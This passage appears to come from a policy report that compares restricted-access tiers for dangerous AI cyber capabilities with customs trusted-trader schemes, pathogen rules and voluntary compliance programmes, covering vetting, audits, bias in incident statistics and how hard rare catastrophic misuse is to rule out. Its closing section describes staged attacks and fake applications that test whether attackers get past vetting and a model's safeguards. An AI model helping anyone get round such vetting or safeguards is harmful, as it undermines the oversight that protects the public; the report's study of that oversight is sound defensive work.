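Samsung and SK Hynix had already begun to look for alternatives. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly test AMEC tools*, relays a report that both started testing etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese supplier, about two years earlier. The tests began before the withdrawal, so it didn't cause them, but the companies evidently doubted that they could rely on American equipment. If they switch, the United States will lose the sales and some of its power to set conditions.

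Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing their spending on equipment for their Chinese factories through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026). In October 2026 they were modernising the factories to make more advanced chips, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026), which cites Reuters. Both companies still need American licences every year, and Samsung said it was working closely with the American government. In 2025 the United States was reportedly refusing to license equipment for upgrades. It is unclear whether it has relaxed that policy or the companies are using equipment that the policy doesn't cover.

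A security company that builds its service on a restricted AI model could be in a worse position than the chipmakers, who had four months' notice and whose installed machines kept working when the status ended. An AI model stays on the developer's servers, so a member can lose all access in a minute, and Anthropic's terms let it withdraw access at any time. A sensible member will therefore keep a second model ready, perhaps one it can download.

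Developers could reduce this problem by treating misconduct differently from changes of policy. They should still immediately cut off a member suspected of an attack. But if a developer merely decides to stop serving a certain type of customer, it could give existing members 120 days and let them finish work in progress. It could not promise this when it discovers that a model is more dangerous than it had thought, and members should know that before they build on the model.

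### What carries over to a model reached online

Background checks on individuals don't depend on anything physical. The FBI has checked everyone approved under the Select Agent Program, an average of 40 people at each organisation. AI developers mostly leave background checks to the member. Developers can't search the FBI's files, so the government would have to run this kind of check for them, which looks feasible for the most dangerous tier. If each of the roughly 200 organisations from Project Glasswing used the Specialized tier's full allowance of 25 users, the FBI would have about 5,000 people to check, fewer than it has already approved for access to pathogens. The check would reveal less about people who have spent their lives abroad.

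A list of controlled items would work less well for AI. A laboratory knows whether it has anthrax, and officials can review the list every two years because new pathogens are rare. A model's abilities are harder to define, and OpenAI released several generations of cyber models in 2026. Lists of tasks would be more practical. The Select Agent Program requires even registered laboratories to get separate approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs. It received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. An AI developer could require separate approval for a handful of tasks, such as writing exploits for power station control systems, but this would work only while such requests remained rare. AI biology programmes could use the government's list of pathogens directly.

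A two-person rule works better online than in a laboratory. Software can withhold an answer until a second person approves the request, so neither user can avoid the rule by working alone at night. The second person doesn't need a protective suit and can be in a different building. But someone who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them.

Select Agent Program inspectors work for the Department of Agriculture and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which earn nothing from admitting a laboratory. The agencies aren't entirely neutral, since 13% of registered organisations are also federal. The inspectors have a legal right to enter the organisations they inspect. A similar body could inspect the members of an AI tier about once a year if the tier had a few hundred organisations. It would check who has accounts and how well each organisation protects them, and it would need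 the developer's logs to see what members had done.

Legal penalties could also be extended to AI access, but only a legislature can create them. Someone who lies to get into an AI tier today is in much the same legal position as Harris was in 1995. Prosecutors might charge him with fraud, or with hacking if he attacks somebody, but the most a developer can do is close his account. A law against obtaining restricted access by deception would let police act before an attack, as the later rules would have let them do with Harris. The law would have to define restricted access clearly, or honest researchers might fear prosecution for a mistake on a form.

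The rest of the pathogen rules depend on having a physical object to guard. A laboratory that leaves the program must prove that it has destroyed its agents or sent them to another registered laboratory. A member of an AI access program has no copy of the model to destroy, so removing the member is much easier. But the member may have kept every exploit the model wrote, and nobody can inventory those copies the way they can count vials in a freezer. Locked rooms, alarms and approval before each transfer make sense for the developer's own servers, because someone who steals the model can use it without an account.

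Neither kind of control works well when people can get the same thing elsewhere. Morse notes that someone with modest training can isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature, so restricting laboratory stocks may give a false sense of security. The rules do more to limit access to smallpox, which no longer circulates. Vetting for an AI tier likewise loses most of its value once a downloadable model has the same abilities.

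## What certification has been shown to change

Customs agencies say certification speeds up trade, keeps members within the rules and makes smuggling harder. Economists have tested the trade claim in several countries, mostly with encouraging results. Hardly anyone has tested whether firms follow the rules better after joining, and the security figures agencies publish can't show whether members are safer than other traders.

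The main reason is that a customs agency has data on every legal shipment but learns of a violation only when somebody finds it. Bellezza and Staggs (2023), in *Secure and Trade-Efficient Borders?*, examined whether mutual recognition agreements help borders let in good trade and keep out bad. They listed 147 agreements signed between 2007 and 2020 and found, in a preliminary draft, that legal trade rose between the signatories. They did not study smuggling because there are no reliable data on it.

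### Exports before and after certification

Mexico certified the first firm under its security scheme in March 2012. Carballo and colleagues studied the scheme's effects using records of every Mexican export transaction from 2009 to 2014. They used differences-in-differences, which compares the change among certified exports with the change among others over the same period. If certified exports rose 8% while similar ones rose 5%, they would attribute 3 percentage points to certification and the rest to the general trend.

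Growing firms may be more likely to apply, which would make certification look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore compared exports from the same firm in the same year. Suppose a car-parts maker is certified in June. The researchers can compare the products and destinations it ships to only before June with those it ships to afterwards. Anything that affects the whole firm, such as a new manager, affects both sets and cancels out. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if each firm had been certified one or two years earlier. They found no effect, which suggests that the exports were not already growing faster before certification.

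Customs inspected certified shipments less often and released them faster. Carballo and colleagues report that export growth was 73% higher with certification. Average growth was 3.8% a year, so they put the gain at 2.8 percentage points, or 1.8 points when they gave more weight to large export flows. They also estimate that Mexico's exports from 2012 to 2014 would have been about 6% smaller without the scheme.

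These numbers don't fit together well. Members accounted for 40% of exports by 2014. Even if all their exports had grown 1.8 percentage points a year faster, total exports would have been only about 2% higher after three years. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers' equation measures a one-off jump in exports when a product first ships under the certificate, which they then describe as faster growth.

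The method may also slightly overstate the effect of certification. An export flow, meaning one product that one firm sends to one country, counted as certified in a given year if at least one shipment left under the certificate. A product that ships every month nearly always meets that condition, but one that the firm stopped selling in February often doesn't, so products that sold well were more likely to count as certified. The researchers got similar results when they counted a flow only if more than half of its shipments left under the certificate, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Certification probably raised exports, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

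Exports also rose by more than the shorter delays could explain, especially to distant countries and to countries with certification schemes of their own. Carballo and colleagues infer that foreign buyers took the certificate as a sign of quality. China's tax authority made a cleaner test of that idea possible in 2015, when it began publishing the names of firms with its top rating for tax compliance. *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross-Border Trade* (She, Yao and Zhao, 2025) found that these firms' exports then rose 7.4% relative to other firms', mostly among small and young companies. Top-rated firms had similar privileges before 2015, so the main change was that foreign buyers could now look them up.

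An official label can therefore raise a firm's sales without making the firm safer. If a security consultancy wins clients because it belongs to an AI access tier, that is not evidence that the tier prevents attacks.

### Where the trade gains disappear

In *VIP Pass to Markets*, Emlinger and Guimbard (2024) compared French firms' exports before and after certification, using 2008 to 2018 data and a list of 1,752 certified firms. Certification raised exports only to countries that applied non-tariff measures, such as food-safety rules or technical standards. This makes sense, because a certificate that reduces checks has little value where there are few checks.

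Surprisingly, the gains came mainly in countries with no mutual recognition agreement with the EU, where customs officers had no obligation to treat a certified French firm better. Simpler procedures at home, or buyers' confidence in the certificate, may explain part of this. The agreements still mattered, since certified firms exported more after the EU signed one and uncertified firms did not.

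Irfan (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia*, reports a much larger effect, a 35% rise in members' imports. The study has serious problems. Indonesia issued its first certificates in 2015, but the data include 49 firms marked as certified in 2014. Irfan also removed the top 5% of import values, which probably excluded many of the large importers that such schemes attract. Irfan cites a Brazilian study that found a 14.8% rise, and a comparison of 217 countries that found no significant effect on border efficiency.

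Dincer and Tekin-Koru (2018), in *Do AEO Programs Facilitate Trade?*, found that the apparent effect of trusted-trader schemes on trade depended on the method used to measure it. They studied the 57 members of an organisation of Islamic countries, 12 of which had a scheme by 2018. In the data for 2017 alone, countries with a scheme traded more. The effect disappeared when the researchers followed pairs of countries from 2000 to 2017 and controlled for other changes in each country. A single year's figures can mislead because countries with well-run customs services may trade more and also be more likely to start a scheme.

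This result doesn't contradict the Mexican one, because many of the schemes were new or tiny. Azerbaijan's had only two members, and certification could double two companies' exports without visibly changing a country's trade.

Agencies' own evaluations deserve more suspicion. Nigeria's customs service reported a 77.11% improvement in trade efficiency among its 51 certified companies, according to BusinessDay's *Operating costs slash in half as duty remittances rise*. That figure seems too precise for so few firms. Because it covers only certified companies, it also can't separate the effect of certification from anything else that changed that year, such as new software that sped up clearance for everyone.

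### Members were better before they joined

Certified firms may break fewer rules because certification improved them (a treatment effect) or because firms that were already careful joined (a selection effect). Carballo and colleagues found a selection effect in Mexico. They checked customs data from 2009 to 2011, before the scheme existed, for irregularities in each firm's exports, and firms that later joined already had better records.

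Even this comparison may make members look more compliant than they are. About 97% of them had come from an older customs programme whose firms were inspected less often, and fewer inspections find fewer irregularities. If the comparison included exporters outside that programme, some of the difference would be due to members being inspected less.

A certification scheme can improve security even if it only identifies firms that are already careful, as in the airport models. But an agency that wrongly assumes such a scheme also makes firms more careful will overestimate the benefit of expanding it. If the agency lowers the entry standard to admit more firms, the new members will be less careful than the existing ones, and certification won't make them as careful.

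Studies that compare the same firms' violations before and after certification are hard to find. Mexico's records could support one, because they show which shipments were irregular and how serious each irregularity was. A researcher would have to count irregularities per inspection, because members get fewer inspections once they join and so would appear to improve even if they changed nothing. Preferably, the researcher would use only inspections that customs had chosen at random.

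The American figures don't provide the missing evidence. *Accountability and transparency features* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2024) reports a 98% compliance rate for CTPAT, but that rate measures whether firms have the required procedures, not whether anyone smuggles goods through those firms.

A 2010 survey of CTPAT members comes closer to measuring change. About 52% of firms said they had a formal system for managing supply-chain risk before they joined. Most of the others presumably had to create one, because CTPAT requires a risk assessment. Of the firms that already had a system, 88% agreed at least somewhat that joining had made them better at managing risk. CTPAT therefore probably changes firms' procedures, but this evidence comes from members' own accounts, and a survey can't show whether the new procedures stopped any smuggling.

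### Pollution and workplace safety

Researchers know more about voluntary schemes where someone routinely measures conduct. American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a scheme, so members can't look cleaner just because inspectors visit them less.

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' emissions with those of other chemical firms and found that members were improving more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector had also been more likely to join. The industry association had no real penalties for members that performed poorly, so a heavy polluter could benefit from the scheme's reputation without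 paying to clean up.

Self-policing had better results under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for firms that find and report their own violations. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that firms that reported themselves went on to comply better and pollute less, and that regulators moved their attention to other firms. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that firms were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had promised under threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance.

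Injury statistics for the Voluntary Protection Programs, which certify workplace safety, have the same problem as CTPAT's statistics. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts member workplaces from routine inspections and has advertised that their injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But a workplace normally needs a below-average rate to join, so most of that difference could have existed before it joined. GAO's 2009 audit, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, found that OSHA had not properly assessed the programs' effect and that some members' injury rates were above their industry's average.

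Promises seem to change conduct mainly when someone keeps checking compliance. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest once engineers began repeating the auditors' readings. This suggests that a signed usage policy for access to dangerous AI capabilities will do little without monitoring. The worst applicants are also the least likely to improve after admission, so a developer shouldn't admit a careless firm in the hope that membership will make it more careful.

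### One percent of incidents and half of imports

CTPAT members bring in over 51% of imports by value but were involved in about 1% of the security incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that members' cargo has about one hundredth as many incidents per dollar as other cargo.

That conclusion would be wrong, mainly because of express parcels. According to GAO, CBP recorded about 215,000 incidents, 81% of which involved express carriers, which deliver small packages door to door. Import value is a bad measure of opportunities for smuggling. A member might import $2 million of phones in one container, while 10,000 online shoppers import the same value of goods in 10,000 parcels. If every shipment had the same chance of leading to a seizure, the parcels would produce 10,000 times as many seizures per dollar.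 If none of the members' incidents involved express parcels, members' share of the remaining incidents would be about 5%.

The share varies even more by type of transport. For each type, the table compares all the incidents CBP recorded with those it logged against CTPAT carriers.

| Transport | All incidents | Logged against CTPAT carriers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aircraft | 21,636 | 888 | 4% |
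| Commercial ships | 10,696 | 654 | 6% |
| Commercial trucks | 4,475 | 306 | 7% |
| Trains | 323 | 208 | 64% |

The match is rough, because the two counts come from different records and CBP may log one seizure against several members. A few large railways probably carry most of the freight, and at least two of the biggest were members, so the last row is not evidence that certification makes railways dangerous. To compare members with non-members, CBP would need to know how many shipments each group moved by each type of transport.

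The count also depends on what CBP chooses to record. Log entries for members' incidents rose from 245 in fiscal 2023 to 1,043 in fiscal 2024, while all recorded cargo incidents rose by only 19%. Most of the increase came from trademark violations, which rose from none to 374, and a miscellaneous category, which rose from 16 to 371. CBP had widened what it recorded at about that time. Over the same year, members' drug incidents fell from 200 to 99. These figures could therefore be used to argue either that members' security had become four times worse or that it had become twice as good.

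### Correcting for lighter inspection

Even a perfect count of shipments would leave another bias. CBP rewards members with fewer examinations, so it has fewer chances to catch them.

Imagine 10,000 shipments from members and 10,000 from other firms. Officers examine 100 of the members' shipments and find 4 violations. They examine 400 of the others and find 20. Members' recorded rate is 4 in 10,000, a fifth of the others' 20 in 10,000. But officers found violations in 4% of the members' shipments they opened and in 5% of the others. If they chose shipments at random and were equally good at searching both groups, members' true rate is 0.8 of the others'. In general,

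$$\text{ratio of true rates} = \frac{\text{ratio of recorded rates}}{\text{ratio of examination rates}}$$

which here is 0.2 divided by 0.25.

The answer depends heavily on how much less often officers examine members. CBP said in a 2014 guide that shipments from Tier 2 members were about 3.5 times less likely to get a security examination than those from non-members, and that shipments from Tier 3 members were 9 times less likely. In a budget document, it said that importers in the scheme were 4 to 6 times less likely to get any examination. The table applies these figures to a group whose recorded rate is a fifth of other firms'.

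| How often officers examine members, compared with others | Members' true rate, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.2 |
| 3.5 times less often | 0.7 |
| 4 times less often | 0.8 |
| 6 times less often | 1.2 |
| 9 times less often | 1.8 |

The same seizure record could therefore come from members who are five times safer than other firms or nearly twice as risky. When GAO checked CBP's data for fiscal years 2011 to 2015, it could not tell how often officers examined members' shipments. Examination rates were not consistently lower for members than for other firms, or for Tier 2 members than for Tier 1. The results surprised CBP's staff, who then found apparent errors in the data or the formulas. GAO has since accepted that CBP fixed the problem, but nobody can say which row of the table applies to those years.

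Real examinations aren't random, either. If officers open a member's container only when they have a tip, they will find violations in a high share of those they open, and the correction will make members look worse than they are. If smugglers inside certified firms are better at hiding things, the correction will make members look safer than they are. Even a reliable figure of 0.8 would not show that certification had helped, because the members might have been at 0.8 before they joined.

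An AI developer that reviews members more closely than other users will get data with the opposite bias. If it reviews members five times as often and both groups misuse the model at the same rate, it will record five times as much misuse among members. It could then wrongly conclude that its vetting had failed.

### What AI developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about what their models find than about what members do with them. OpenAI's completion rates and Anthropic's count of the vulnerabilities Glasswing's partners found show that the tools work, but a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix.

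The share of reported flaws that get fixed can decide whether a tier is worthwhile. In the earlier example, members had to prevent 3.6% of the harm caused by outside attackers to offset the harm done by malicious members. Suppose members report 5,000 equally dangerous flaws to the software's maintainers, who fix 200 of them (4%), and members contribute nothing else. Members would then offset the harm only if the 5,000 flaws would otherwise have led to 90% of all outside harm, which is implausible. If maintainers eventually fixed half of the flaws, that figure would fall to about 7%. Whether the tier does more good than harm could therefore depend more on how fast maintainers work than on how many flaws members find.

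A developer could report the share of serious flaws that maintainers fix within 90 days and the number that attackers exploit before they are fixed. It could also report confirmed cases of misuse per 100,000 member sessions. The companies' access rules give no misuse rate, and without one outsiders can see some of a tier's benefits but almost none of its harms.

### A fair test

Customs could find out whether members are safer with little work, by choosing shipments by lottery, at the same rate for members and others, and opening them whatever their risk score. If 2% of other firms' shipments broke the rules and 1% of members' did, officers would need to examine about 2,300 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For both groups together, that is about 13 examinations a day for a year, at borders where more than 88,500 containers arrive daily. Rarer violations are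 much harder to study. If the rates were 2 in 10,000 for other firms and 1 in 10,000 for members, as they might be for hidden drugs, officers would need about 235,000 examinations from each group.

An AI developer could do the same with its logs. Each month it would draw a random sample of sessions from members and from other users who do security work, including sessions its software had not flagged. Reviewers would decide whether each session broke the rules without being told which group it came from, although they could often identify members from the permissive answers. The developer could also use the violations its software had missed to estimate how many others it was missing.

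Random audits would show whether members behave better than other users, but not whether access changes anything. To measure the effect of access, the developer could phase in admission by lottery. Suppose 400 hospitals and utilities pass vetting in January, but the developer has staff to set up only 200 each quarter, so it draws lots for who goes first. By April the early group has repaired an average of five serious flaws per organisation, and the waiting group four. If individual results typically differ from the average by about three flaws, a gap of one is more than three times what chance would usually produce. The developer could then reasonably attribute the extra repaired flaw per organisation to access.

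The lottery does little harm if the developer couldn't have admitted everyone at once anyway. The developer should still immediately admit any organisation that is under attack, and leave it out of the comparison. A second lottery could test whether closer monitoring reduces misuse. The developer would tell a random half of its members that it will audit them twice as often, then compare misuse in the two halves using random samples of equal size. If it compared everything its audits found instead, it would catch more misuse in the more heavily audited half just because it checked that half more.

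The developer should also publish the number of applications, members, individual users, sessions and random audits alongside the violations, because removing 12 members could indicate a disaster in a tier of 200 or very good conduct in a tier of 20,000. If it changes what counts as a violation, it should report both the old and new counts for a year, so that nobody mistakes a new definition for a rise in violations, as could happen with CTPAT's figures for 2024. It should choose its measures and targets before it sees the results, so that outside auditors have more to judge the program by than the EU's auditors had.

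### Why a clean record can't rule out a disaster

Suppose an auditor reviews 300 member sessions at random and finds no misuse. The true rate could still be above zero, because the auditor may have been lucky. If a fraction *p* of sessions involve misuse, the chance of finding none in *n* audits is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean audits, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rate is probably below 1% after 300 clean audits and below 0.1% after 3,000.

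That is good enough for common misuse. In the earlier example, though, only about one member in 2,250 was malicious. Showing that the rate was no higher than that would take about 6,750 clean audits under the rule. An auditor who never checked the same member twice would need only about 4,700, because the whole tier has 8,986 members, but that is still more than half of them. These figures assume that an audit always detects a malicious member. If audits detect only 30% of malicious members, the upper limit on the rate after *n* clean audits rises from 3/*n* to 10/*n*.

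Catastrophic misuse might require only one session. If each member runs 20 sessions a month, the tier has about 2.2 million sessions a year. Ruling out a rate of one catastrophe a year would take about 6.5 million clean sessions, or three full years in which the developer checked every session without missing any misuse. By the same rule, after ten years without a catastrophe, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year, or one every three or four years.

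Suppose access is worth $50,000 a year to each of the 8,982 honest members, or about $449 million a year in total, and a catastrophe would cost $10 billion. The tier is then worthwhile only if catastrophes happen less often than about once every 22 years. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about 67 years without a catastrophe, and the members and models would have changed many times by then.

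The same problem applies to the threat that inspired CTPAT. Twenty-five years without a nuclear weapon arriving in a container would show only that such arrivals probably happen less than once every eight years on average. It would not show that CTPAT had prevented any, because there might have been none without the scheme.

A developer can learn more by testing each safeguard separately. With fake applications and staged attacks, it might find that vetting admits 5% of malicious applicants and that the model's remaining safeguards fail to block 2% of catastrophic requests. Several hundred tests would be enough to estimate each figure roughly. If the failures were independent, one attacker in 1,000 would get past both. But someone skilled enough to fool the reviewers is probably also better at getting past the remaining safeguards. If those safeguards failed against 20% of the attackers who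 passed vetting, one attacker in 100 would succeed, ten times as many as the separate tests suggested.
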